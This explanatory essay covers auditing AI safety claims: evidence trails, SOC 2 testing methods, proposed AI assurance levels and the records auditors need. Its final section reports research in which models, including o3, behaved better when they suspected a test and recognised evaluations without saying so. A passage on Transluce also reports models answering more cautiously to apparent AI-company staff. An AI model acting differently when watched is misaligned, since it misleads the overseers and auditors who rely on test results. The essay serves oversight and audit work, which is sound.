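# Evidence Trails for Auditing AI Safety Evaluations, Red-Team Logs and Release Decisions

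## What an evidence trail is and who needs one

An evidence trail is a set of linked records that lets someone who was not present trace a claim back to the tests and decisions behind it. Financial auditors use such trails routinely. An auditor who doubts a sales figure can follow it through the ledger to an invoice and a bank payment. Companies that build the most capable AI models make safety claims when they release them. A developer may state that a model gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or that the filters around it withstood determined attack. Such claims are much newer than financial ones, and outsiders have no comparable way to trace most of them.

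The trail matters most to people who have to rely on a claim but took no part in the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, insurers, investors and policymakers. A hospital choosing a model wants to know whether the promised safeguards exist. An insurer needs figures to price a policy, and some insurers have excluded harm from AI altogether, partly because they lack those figures. After an accident, a regulator will want to know what the company knew on the day of release. All of these people have reason not to take the developer's word for it, because the company that judges whether a model is safe enough also earns money by releasing it.

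### From a safety evaluation to a release

The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association, describes its members' usual practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The process is roughly the same at every company, though details differ.

An evidence trail begins with a threshold, the level of ability at which a model would need extra protection. The developer writes this down in a policy often called a frontier safety framework. In an invented example, a model crosses the hacking threshold if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

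Staff then test a particular version of the model. They give it practice networks to attack, decide which tools and how much time it may use, run each task several times and score the results. Those choices can change the scores, because a model given clumsy prompts or too little time will look weaker than it is. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call capability elicitation. Nine countries and the European Union publish joint guidance on this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best Practice* (2026) warns that evaluators who elicit poorly can badly misjudge what a model can do.

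If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who may use it. Testers, called red-teamers, then try to defeat these safeguards. They may press the model repeatedly over a long conversation, or rephrase a refused request until the model complies. The evidence that a safeguard held is that these attempts failed, so its strength depends on how many attempts the testers made and how skilled they were.

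The developer then summarises thousands of runs in a handful of scores, and summarises those scores in a few paragraphs of an internal risk report and of the system card, the document it publishes alongside a model. Finally, a person or committee judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and approves the release, delays it or attaches conditions. Outsiders can find it hard to learn even who makes this decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a rating of developers by a campaigning non-profit, reports that it remained unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

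The path can break between one step and the next. The company may release a later version than the one it tested. It may revise the threshold after seeing the score. The summary may omit the one run in which the model got into the network, and the committee may read only the summary. An evidence trail guards against this by linking each step to the one before it, so that a reader can trace a sentence in the system card to a score, the score to the runs that produced it, and the runs to a dated version of the model.

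### Why a published report does not let a reader check the path

System cards can be long and informative, but a reader cannot reconstruct the testing from them. The developer chooses which results to print and shortens the description of each test, often to a line or two. Suppose a card reports a score of three out of twenty on the practice networks. To interpret that score, a reader would need to know how many attempts the model had at each network, what software it could use, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the team ran any other hacking tests.

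Brundage and colleagues found that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail for a reader to tell whether its results generalise and whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, some system cards mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, and some developers did not name the evaluators they used, so readers could not ask those evaluators for the missing details.

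Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. They already withhold details of how a model might help a weapons programme, because publishing them would help such a programme. An exact description of a filter would show attackers how to get round it. Companies also have trade secrets and customers' data to protect. Brundage and colleagues propose a practice used in other industries, in which an independent expert examines the confidential material and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on. Without access to the missing material, readers cannot tell whether a gap was left for security or to avoid embarrassment.

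### Three ways of checking a claim

A person with that access can repeat the test, inspect the records or question the people who did the work.

Repeating the test is the most direct way to check a result. The checker runs the same tasks with the same prompts and scoring rules and compares the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this often reveals subtle faults, such as mistakes in the original test code or scores that change sharply when a few words of the prompt are changed. The checker needs nearly the same version of the model and complete instructions, which the Forum concedes are often hard to get. Models also give different answers from one run to the next, so a small gap between two scores proves little. Checkers can also run their own tests, and agreement between two different methods supports a conclusion more strongly than agreement between two runs of the same method.

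Even a good new test cannot show what a company did before it released a model. Suppose a company releases a model in September and someone repeats its safety test in December. The repeat may confirm the score the company reported, but it cannot establish that the company ran the test before the release or that the person who approved the release saw the score. It also cannot rule out unreported tests with worse results.

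The checker needs records from the time to do that. Dated files can show what the team ran, in what order, and what information the decision-makers had. They also let a reviewer test the reasoning. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the section of an Anthropic risk report on the use of AI in AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied in part on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Re-running a benchmark would not have exposed this weakness in the argument.

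Records have their own limits. The Frontier Model Forum notes that documents describe how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it does work, and that reviewing a test's design will miss errors that arise only when the test runs. A reviewer also sees only the files that staff made, kept and handed over. Too many records can also make an audit unworkable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, September 2026). He thinks auditors primarily need access to people.

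Staff know things that nobody wrote down, such as which of two conflicting spreadsheets the team used, or who objected in a meeting without minutes. Suppose a folder holds eighteen runs, numbered from 1 to 20 with two missing. Repeating the test will not recover the missing runs. An engineer may explain that they crashed, and a crash report from that afternoon would support her account. Without the report, the checker has only her word, and she may misremember or want to avoid embarrassing her employer. Interviews are therefore most useful for finding out where to look. Developers have begun to allow for them. The access that OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations in November 2026 includes discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

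### Evaluators and auditors

Testing a model and checking a company's claims about it are different jobs, though one organisation may do both. An evaluator measures something, such as how well a model hacks or how often it deceives its users. An auditor compares a claim the company has made with a stated standard, using evidence that the company does not fully control. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction between "evaluation", which is any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification", which is confirming that a specific claim is true. They use "audit" for a systematic examination by a qualified party that assures others that information is accurate or that a company meets a standard.

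People blurred the distinction early on. In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release, and some observers began calling it an auditor. Its founder, Beth Barnes, replied in a post on 30 May 2024, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that METR had not intended to claim it had audited anything. She described the early work as informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies, nobody had formally committed to considering them in deployment decisions, and METR had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

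That statement describes 2024, and METR's role has grown since. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR now describes its work on risk as assessments, independent reviews and capability evaluations. It accepts no payment for this work, though companies supply access and computing credits. Brundage and colleagues go further than METR does and count its earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first real audits, at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

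The distinction affects how much weight a reader can give to an outside group named in a system card. A group described as having independently tested a model may have spent a week on an early version, without seeing the company's own results. Such a group may not have tried to check the company's claims, and its work does not confirm them.

### Four properties of good evidence

Whatever method a checker uses, the worth of each item of evidence depends on its relevance, reliability, completeness and integrity.

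Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim. For example, the evaluators in the early GPT-4 tests had several early versions of the model but not the final one, which OpenAI said had improvements that mattered for some of the abilities being tested. Even sound results about those versions were therefore weaker evidence about the model the public received.

A measurement is reliable if it can support the conclusions people draw from it. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. If a model can recognise a developer's staff during a test, the results may therefore make its behaviour towards other users look better than it is.

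Completeness means that nothing relevant is missing. For example, a red-team log might record 200 attempts on a filter, all unsuccessful, when the team made 212. Even if every entry is genuine and the log is persuasive, the checker can't tell from the log alone that twelve attempts are missing, so they need a count from another source.

A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was made. If a log is an ordinary text file, an employee can delete a line after an accident without leaving a trace. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), grades evidence by whether tampering would show. An agent's own account of its actions gets zero, the lowest grade. A provider's logs without a digital signature get one, and only records that pass every check get three. The evidence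 as a whole gets the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. This rule is strict but sensible, because one forged record makes the trail unreliable even if the others are sound.

### The position in late 2026

AI developers now say they want outside scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside their companies, and the signatories of that month's voluntary White House Accord have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported.

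What those auditors should accept as proof is still undecided. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the signatories set no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that they did not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the omissions she lists are real.

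Parts of a standard exist. In October, the American Institute of CPAs teamed up with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certification for AI systems and agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as a review of business risk. That will help a firm decide whether to buy an AI product, but checking a developer's claim that its model falls below a threshold for biological weapons is a different task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has written guidance for outside evaluators, but it covers only automated tests, not red-teaming, tests of agents or the interpretation of results. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same release, one accepting the company's summary of its red-team work and the other insisting on records of every attempt, with no agreed rule for deciding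 whether the evidence was sufficient.

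## How a SOC 2 examination collects and tests evidence

Businesses often rely on systems they cannot inspect, such as an online payroll service that stores their employees' bank details. Many ask the service for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. To produce one, an independent accountant examines the service's controls, the procedures it uses to manage risks, against criteria published by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). Accountants developed the method for matters such as passwords and backups, and it may or may not suit AI safety claims, but it has agreed rules about what counts as enough evidence.

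### The company's description and its assertion

Suppose a payroll service wants a report covering January to June. Its managers first describe the system the accountant will examine, following the AICPA's *Description Criteria* (2025). They then sign an assertion. According to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a chart on the US Department of Labor's website, they assert that the description matches the system they ran, that the controls were suitably designed, and that the controls operated effectively throughout the period. The accountant gives an opinion on each claim.

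"Effectively" means well enough to give reasonable assurance that the company kept its commitments. These are the promises it has made in contracts, service agreements and public statements such as a privacy notice. The company therefore sets part of the standard it is examined against. If the payroll service has promised to restore a failed system within a day, the auditor examines whether its controls support that promise, but leaves the customer to judge whether a day is fast enough.

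### The criteria and the choice of controls

The rest of the standard comes from the Trust Services Criteria. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) divides them into the five categories in its title. Security means that the system is protected against unauthorised access and damage. Availability means that customers can use the system when they need it, and processing integrity means that it handles data completely, accurately and on time. Confidentiality covers any information the company has undertaken to protect, while privacy covers only personal information. An examination may address one or more categories. Security requires only a core set of common criteria, and each of the other categories adds its own criteria to that set.

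For the common criteria on change management, the auditor considers how a company identifies the need for changes, makes them using a controlled process and prevents unauthorised ones. This matters for payroll because one altered line of code could send wages to the wrong account.

The criteria let the company decide how to achieve this. The payroll service's control is that a second engineer must approve every software change before it goes live. Another company might rely on automated tests and a release manager. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion to help companies choose their controls, but companies don't have to address every one. It revised these points in 2022, and EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that the additions included one on how companies identify, test and install software patches.

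This flexibility lets a start-up and a large bank use the same criteria, but two SOC 2 reports can cover quite different controls. A customer therefore has to check which controls the auditor tested.

Before testing whether staff follow a control, the auditor asks whether it would work if they did. If the payroll service let engineers approve their own changes, the control would be badly designed even if they always followed it.

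### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months.

For a Type 1 report, it may be enough for the payroll service to show an auditor its written approval rule and the supporting software settings on 30 June. That evidence does not show whether engineers skipped the approval during a busy week in March. For a Type 2 report, the auditor has to test what happened in March, and the report describes those tests and their results. A Type 1 report does not include a detailed list of tests or an opinion on how the controls operated.

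New companies often start with a Type 1 examination because they have no history to examine. Only a Type 2 report offers much evidence to a customer worried about what staff do when they are in a hurry.

### Four ways to test a control

Auditors test controls by inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) defines these methods in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. The PCAOB regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. SOC 2 auditors work under AICPA standards but use the same four methods.

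Inquiry means asking people who know how a control works. The auditor might ask the head of engineering how approvals work and what happens when the second engineer is on holiday. The answers help her plan the other tests, but the PCAOB does not let an auditor conclude that a control is effective just by asking company staff. A manager may describe the rule instead of what staff actually do, or may not know that the night shift ignores it.

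In observation, the auditor watches someone do the work, such as an engineer reviewing a change. This shows that the engineer knows the procedure and can carry it out, but it covers only the time the auditor is watching, and people tend to be more careful when an auditor is present.

Inspection means examining records. For a change released in March, the auditor can open the ticket and see who requested it, who approved it and when. Because she can do this for any date in the period, inspection supplies much of the evidence in a Type 2 examination. However, a ticket only shows that somebody clicked "approve", not whether that person read the code.

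In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats the control. She takes a past change, works through the approver's checklist and checks whether she reaches the same decision. This is slower and needs more skill, but it can expose an approval that should not have been given.

The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original rather than a copy. So a screenshot that the payroll service emails to its auditor is weaker evidence than what she sees when she opens the same screen herself.

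### Checking the list before sampling from it

The payroll service made hundreds of changes in six months, so the auditor will inspect a sample. She first needs the population, the full list of changes, which the company produces. Under AS 1105, an auditor who uses information produced by the company must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. The same concern applies to the company's own checks. If a manager reviews a weekly report of changes, her review is only as reliable as the report. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an association of audit firms, points out this dependence in its summary of the PCAOB's rules.

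Accuracy is the easier half. The auditor picks some entries from the list and compares the dates and names with the original tickets.

Completeness is harder to test, because the auditor has to compare the list with a second source. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, gives the example of an auditor looking for sales that a company failed to record. The auditor should start from the shipping documents, since goods that left the warehouse will appear there even if nobody entered the sale in the accounts.

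For software changes, the equivalent of the shipping document is the deployment log, which the servers write automatically whenever new software goes live. In the example, the company exports a list of 480 tickets. The auditor watches the export to make sure that nobody filters out a month or a team, then compares the list with the deployment log, which shows 503 releases. Twenty of the extra releases are reinstallations of existing software after server faults. The other three are real changes that had no ticket and that nobody approved, so she would not have found them by inspecting all 480 tickets.

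She also has to ask who can edit the log. If the engineers who release software can delete entries, the log may be missing the same changes as the ticket list.

Auditors often test accuracy and completeness poorly. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists this testing among the common areas of deficiency that inspectors found in 2021 and 2022. The step is easy to skip because a list taken directly from the company's own system looks authoritative.

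### What a clean sample shows

The auditor looks into the three unapproved changes separately and draws a random sample from the 480 tickets. Every ticket must have a chance of selection, and the sample should cover the whole six months.

Suppose that a share p of the approvals is faulty. The chance that one randomly chosen approval is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)^n. If she finds no faults, she can ask how high p could be before a clean sample became a one-in-twenty piece of luck. That value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and it solves

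(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For a sample of 25, p is about 11.3%. For a sample of 60 it is about 4.9%.

Even if the auditor finds no exceptions in a sample of 25, as many as one approval in nine might be faulty, which here would mean about 54 of the 480 changes. If a sample of 60 has no exceptions, the figure is about 23. To lower the bound to 1%, the auditor would need 299 sound approvals in a row. The formula assumes a very large population, so the exact bounds for 480 tickets are slightly lower, but population size makes little difference unless the population is small.

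The auditor compares 4.9% with the tolerable rate, the highest failure rate she can accept and still rely on the control. She sets the tolerable rate before looking at the sample. The PCAOB gives an example consistent with this arithmetic. With a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. If she finds two or more, she may conclude that the risk is too high.

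The PCAOB allows auditors to choose a sample by professional judgement rather than a formula, though the sample should ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical one. An auditor who tests only 25 items can still reach a sound conclusion if other evidence supports it.

The arithmetic holds only if the sample is random. If the head of engineering picks the 25 tickets, a clean result is almost no evidence about the other 455. An auditor may also choose suspicious items, such as changes made at midnight. That can be a good way to find faults, but the PCAOB does not allow her to project the result onto the whole population. A larger sample also does not help if the auditor examines a faulty approval and misses the fault.

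She can answer some questions without sampling. A short script could compare the approval time with the release time on all 480 tickets, but she would still need to read a sample to learn whether the approvers had reviewed anything.

### From a finding to an opinion

In the payroll example, the auditor inspects 60 tickets and finds 59 in order. The change on the remaining ticket went live at 14:10 on 14 March, before the second engineer approved it at 16:25.

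The head of engineering says it was an emergency repair. The auditor looks for a fault report from that afternoon and checks whether the company's rules allow later approval in an emergency. If they do, and the fault report exists, the control worked as described. If the rules don't allow it, she has found an exception, an instance in which the control did not operate as the company said. If the ticket had been missing, she would ordinarily have counted that as a failure too under the PCAOB's sampling standard, unless she could test the change another way.

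If it is an exception, one failure in 60 raises the upper bound from 4.9% to about 7.7%, above a tolerable rate of 5%. There are also the three changes with no ticket. The auditor then has to find out why this happened. An engineer who deliberately bypassed the control is a bigger problem than one who forgot a step, because someone who bypassed it once may have done so elsewhere.

She also considers whether another control detected the problem. For example, a manager might compare the deployment log with the tickets every Friday and have already reviewed all four changes. A missing approval does not prove that a change was harmful. The PCAOB gives a similar example, in which a payment may still be proper even though the required approval is not on file.

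A Type 2 report lists each control, the test and the result, so the customer will read that one change in 60 went live before approval and that three had no ticket. The auditor judges separately whether the company met the criterion. If she decides that it did despite these exceptions, perhaps because of the Friday review, she can give a clean opinion with the exceptions still listed. If she decides that the failures mean it did not, she qualifies the opinion and states where the controls fell short. A clean opinion, which people often call "passing" SOC 2, can therefore come with several pages of exceptions, some of which may matter a great deal to a particular customer.

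The auditor restricts use of the SOC 2 report to the company and others who know enough about the system to interpret it, such as customers, prospective customers, business partners and some regulators. A company can commission a SOC 3 report to show the public. That report contains the auditor's opinion but no detailed account of her tests, so the public lacks the evidence it would need to question her opinion.

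### Working papers and the rules for financial audits

A customer who receives the full Type 2 report sees only a summary of the auditor's work. The auditor records the details in working papers. The PCAOB closely regulates these papers for audits of listed companies, but SOC 2 examinations come under the AICPA's attestation standards. The AICPA is revising those standards and asked for comments on its drafts by 30 June, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026).

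The PCAOB sets out its main test in *AS 1215*, in a version that takes effect on 15 December 2026. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work must be able to understand from the file what the team did, when and how thoroughly the work was done, what the team found and what it concluded. The file must also show who did each piece of work and who reviewed it.

The auditor's notes need to be precise enough for somebody else to pull the same sample. "Tested a sample of approvals, no issues" would be inadequate because it doesn't identify which 60 tickets the auditor tested. If she took every fortieth invoice from a sales journal, she can record the journal, the starting invoice and the interval so that a second auditor can rebuild the sample.

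The auditor must also keep significant evidence that contradicts her conclusion. If she concludes that the approval control was effective, the three unapproved changes stay in the file, along with a record of what she did about them. A team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should put the disagreement in writing. Without these rules, the file could contain only evidence that supported the conclusion, and a reviewer couldn't tell that there had been any doubt.

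The rest of the standard protects the file from later editing. The team has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the final version. After that, nobody may delete anything, and staff who add material must record the date, their name and the reason. If a reviewer later asks about a test that the file doesn't mention, the PCAOB does not accept the auditor's oral explanation alone as persuasive evidence that it was done. The firm must keep the file for seven years, a period that Congress directed the PCAOB to require in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

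Auditors have broken these rules. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016) reports that the PCAOB issued an alert in April 2016 about the improper alteration of working papers in connection with its inspections and investigations. Auditors who expect an inspection have the same temptation to alter their records as companies that expect an audit.

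A newer rule (PCAOB, 2025) covers electronic files that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor, such as bank statements. Their outside source normally makes them stronger evidence, but the company could have changed them. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must find out where such a file came from and how the company handled it. They must then test whether the company altered it, or test the controls that would have prevented this.

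### Where the method fails

An honest and careful SOC 2 examination can still give a customer the wrong impression, because the company being examined decides much of what the auditor looks at. Its managers choose which system and which categories the examination covers. If they rent servers from a cloud provider, they can include the provider's controls in the description or leave them out (the carve-out method). The payroll service could obtain a clean report, accurate in every sentence, that covers only security and only its main product, not the mobile app that most employees use. The Center for Audit Quality (2022) acknowledges that when no law or contract dictates the type of engagement, the party that commissions it generally influences the choice, as do the needs of the report's readers. Customers can best protect themselves by comparing the description with the service they are buying.

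The company also pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year, so a SOC 2 auditor who reports too many exceptions may lose the client to a firm that reports fewer. Customers who ask only whether a report exists give the company no reason to prefer the stricter firm. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. The PCAOB recognises a similar risk with specialists hired by the audited company, and requires an auditor who relies on one to consider whether financial or business ties let the company influence the specialist's judgement.

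Compliance companies sell software that supplies ready-made policies and gathers evidence for the auditor. Much of this is harmless, since many companies can use the same policy on password length. Templates become dangerous if they also supply the evidence that staff followed the policy, or the auditor's finding that they did.

In March 2026 an anonymous author, DeepDelver, accused one such company, Delve, of doing this. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company faked evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that then rubber-stamped the reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* summarised the accusations as identical audit reports, invented evidence of security controls and the use of unaccredited firms overseas. Delve publicly disputed the claims and said the reports resembled one another because they used standard industry templates. Several customers announced that they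 were moving to competitors, but this does not show that the accusations are true. Oliver wrote in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that he had not verified the allegations but found them specific enough to take seriously.

Delve's explanation, that the reports share templates, could account for much of their similarity. Two small companies that rent the same cloud servers and buy the same policies will have similar systems, and their auditors may describe them in nearly the same words. Templates would not explain test results written before the tests took place, if that happened. An investigator could check by picking items that the auditors' working papers list as tested and looking for the originals in the customers' own systems.

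The companies that relied on the reports cannot easily do that. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis by a security research firm, warns that businesses may be legally liable if the certifications they depended on prove flawed. Those businesses hold a report that describes a system, lists some tests and gives the results, but someone could write such a report without testing anything.

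## The records an AI safety audit would need

SOC 2 auditors broadly agree on which files to request when they test a control such as the approval of software changes, but there is no settled list for AI safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) makes a detailed proposal. Its 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, evaluators that would gain access if companies adopted the proposal. Being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

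Four proposed AI Assurance Levels indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion. An audit's level depends mostly on how much the auditor had to take on trust.

### What the auditor takes on trust

Suppose a developer claims that its new model falls below its hacking threshold, because the model broke into only three of twenty practice networks.

At level 1 (limited assurance), an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. She sends prompts to several versions of the model through an API. She can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers and switch off the filters that block harmful requests. She sets her own hacking tasks for the model, reads some internal documents and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. However, she accepts the developer's account of how it trained the model, what other models it has and whether staff follow the written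 rules, so she would probably miss a bad result that the developer hid.

Level 2 (moderate assurance) takes months. The auditor re-runs a sample of the developer's own tests to find out whether the model really broke into only three networks. She reads release checklists and decision records, interviews staff in several departments and checks that customers are using the model she examined. This should expose careless work and selective reporting. She still assumes that her samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. If the developer has secretly trained a second, more dangerous model, she will probably miss it.

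At level 3 (high assurance), auditors stay for years and may examine any system, process or decision. They can inspect the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. They also monitor training and releases as they happen. A full account of the company's computing would probably reveal the second model. The auditors still have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Someone other than the developer has to pay them.

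Level 4 (very high assurance) is meant to work even when a rich and determined company tries to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. They also use hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of which program it ran. The authors borrowed this standard from arms control and think governments may need it to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

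The paper's cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit and $1 million or more for level 2. Either of the two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. The paper treats level 2 as equivalent to the "reasonable assurance" that financial auditors give, and acknowledges that some other industries would not consider level 1 an audit.

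They also call the levels preliminary sketches. Each level combines time, access, methods and the auditor's independence, and a real audit could be strong on one and weak on another. For example, an auditor might see every decision record but nothing about the company's use of computing power. Readers will therefore learn more by asking what the auditor took on trust about a particular claim than by looking at the level.

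### Why the authors recommend levels 1 and 2

Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice as of January 2026 at level 1. In the deepest arrangements they knew of, evaluators tested models through an API, saw some internal documents and the models' reasoning, used versions with weaker safeguards, and received private written statements from the company. Brundage and colleagues knew of only one staff interview. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Some companies updated a model during the evaluation, which invalidated earlier results, or substituted a weaker one without notice when their servers were busy.

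The authors recommended level 1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable models. They wanted the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, because those companies would be the first to build the riskiest systems. Level 2 required standard methods and better protection for trade secrets, but no new technology, and they thought it could be ready by mid-2026.

The two higher levels were not yet feasible. Auditors at those levels have to be confident that the company has withheld nothing important, and even a small act can matter a great deal, such as an engineer switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. The information needed to prove a claim is often what the company most needs to protect. Auditors also have to monitor the company continuously, because a conclusion can become wrong within days. The paper suggests placing auditors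 inside the company, as American regulators do at large banks and nuclear power plants. It forecast that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. These forecasts came before Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

### Eleven kinds of record

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list 37 kinds of access an auditor might need, from model weights to casual conversations with employees. The table covers those that matter most for checking a safety claim, and adds excluded runs and red-team logs, which have no separate entry in the appendix. The appendix does not list who holds each record, so the third column gives the likely holder, though this will differ between companies.

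| Record | What it can prove | Likely holder | Why it is hard to obtain or share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and checkpoint (a saved copy from one point in training) | Whether the company released the model it tested | Training and deployment teams | Companies update models often, and a stolen copy would be very valuable |
| Test set-up: prompts, tools, time limits, attempts | Whether the test gave the model a fair chance to show its ability | Evaluation team | A developer could train on leaked questions, and some questions contain dangerous details |
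| Transcripts: prompts, outputs, tool calls and any written reasoning | What the model did in each run | Evaluation team; outside evaluators for their own runs | They may contain harmful instructions, and rivals could train a model on them |
| Scoring code | Whether the reported score follows from the transcripts | Evaluation team | It may include confidential answer keys and depend on internal software |
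| Excluded runs | Whether staff left out unfavourable results | Evaluation team | Staff may have deleted them, and an auditor may not know to ask |
| Red-team logs | How hard testers tried and which attacks worked | Red team and its contractors | A successful attack shows others how to defeat the safeguard |
| Safeguard settings | Which filters and limits protected real users | Deployment and security teams | They change often, differ between customers and could help an attacker |
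| Training and compute records | Whether the company trained or ran models it did not disclose | Infrastructure team; the cloud provider if the company rents computers | They reveal trade secrets, and a full account is technically difficult |
| Incident files | Whether safeguards failed in use and what the company did | Security, safety and legal teams | They may contain customers' data, legal advice and faults not yet repaired |
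| Decision records | Who approved a release, on what evidence and over which objections | Executives, board or safety committee | They mix safety with commercial plans, and some meetings leave no minutes |
| Interviews | How staff worked in practice and where other evidence is | Current and former staff | People forget, and may fear for their jobs |

An auditor learns most by comparing these records. To check the claim about the twenty networks, she runs the scoring code on the twenty transcripts and gets three successes, as reported. The computing records for that week, however, show that the team started twenty-six runs. The other six may have been trials of a faulty setup, or the model may have broken into the network in every one. To find out, she needs the six transcripts and any explanation that staff wrote at the time.

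A run uses computing power even if no one reports it, so computing records can serve the same purpose as the deployment log in the payroll example. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about a company's total computing largely on trust, because accounting for all of it is hard. Auditors would need far fewer records to check a single week of testing.

### Documents or people

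Maurice Chiodo, who told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, would start with the last row of the table. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, since they think an auditor must know who wrote a document and what incentives the writer had before judging it. They knew of only one staff interview, so Chiodo's complaint fairly described practice at the start of 2026.

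Taken literally, though, his claim is too strong. Auditors do not have to read a million documents, because they can sample them and use software to compare long lists. The auditor who found six missing runs did so by comparing two records. If she had only interviewed the team, whoever left out the runs might not have mentioned them. Accounting standards rule out relying on inquiry alone for the same reason.

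Chiodo also thinks an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because auditors cannot check work that none of them understands. Someone who has never trained a model may not notice when an engineer gives an evasive answer. Matching every role would make audits large and expensive. Brundage and colleagues would instead have a lead auditor hire specialists when needed and take responsibility for the whole audit.

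Chiodo himself points out that auditors who have a desk in the company and join the staff for drinks on Fridays may find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A company could reduce the risk by using auditors who work elsewhere and arranging formal interviews with staff, but those auditors would miss the casual remarks that often reveal a problem.

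### Looking inside the model

Even a complete set of transcripts can mislead an auditor if the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) presents evidence that this happens. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote it with AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works.

In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed passages in which it considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Both changes are consistent with o3 behaving better when it suspected a test, though editing the reasoning might have disturbed the model in other ways. An evaluator with ordinary API access could not have run this experiment.

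Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model's activations, the internal values a model computes as it produces an answer. It found signs that the model recognised a test without saying so at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition the model stated. Similarly, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that newer ones no longer do.

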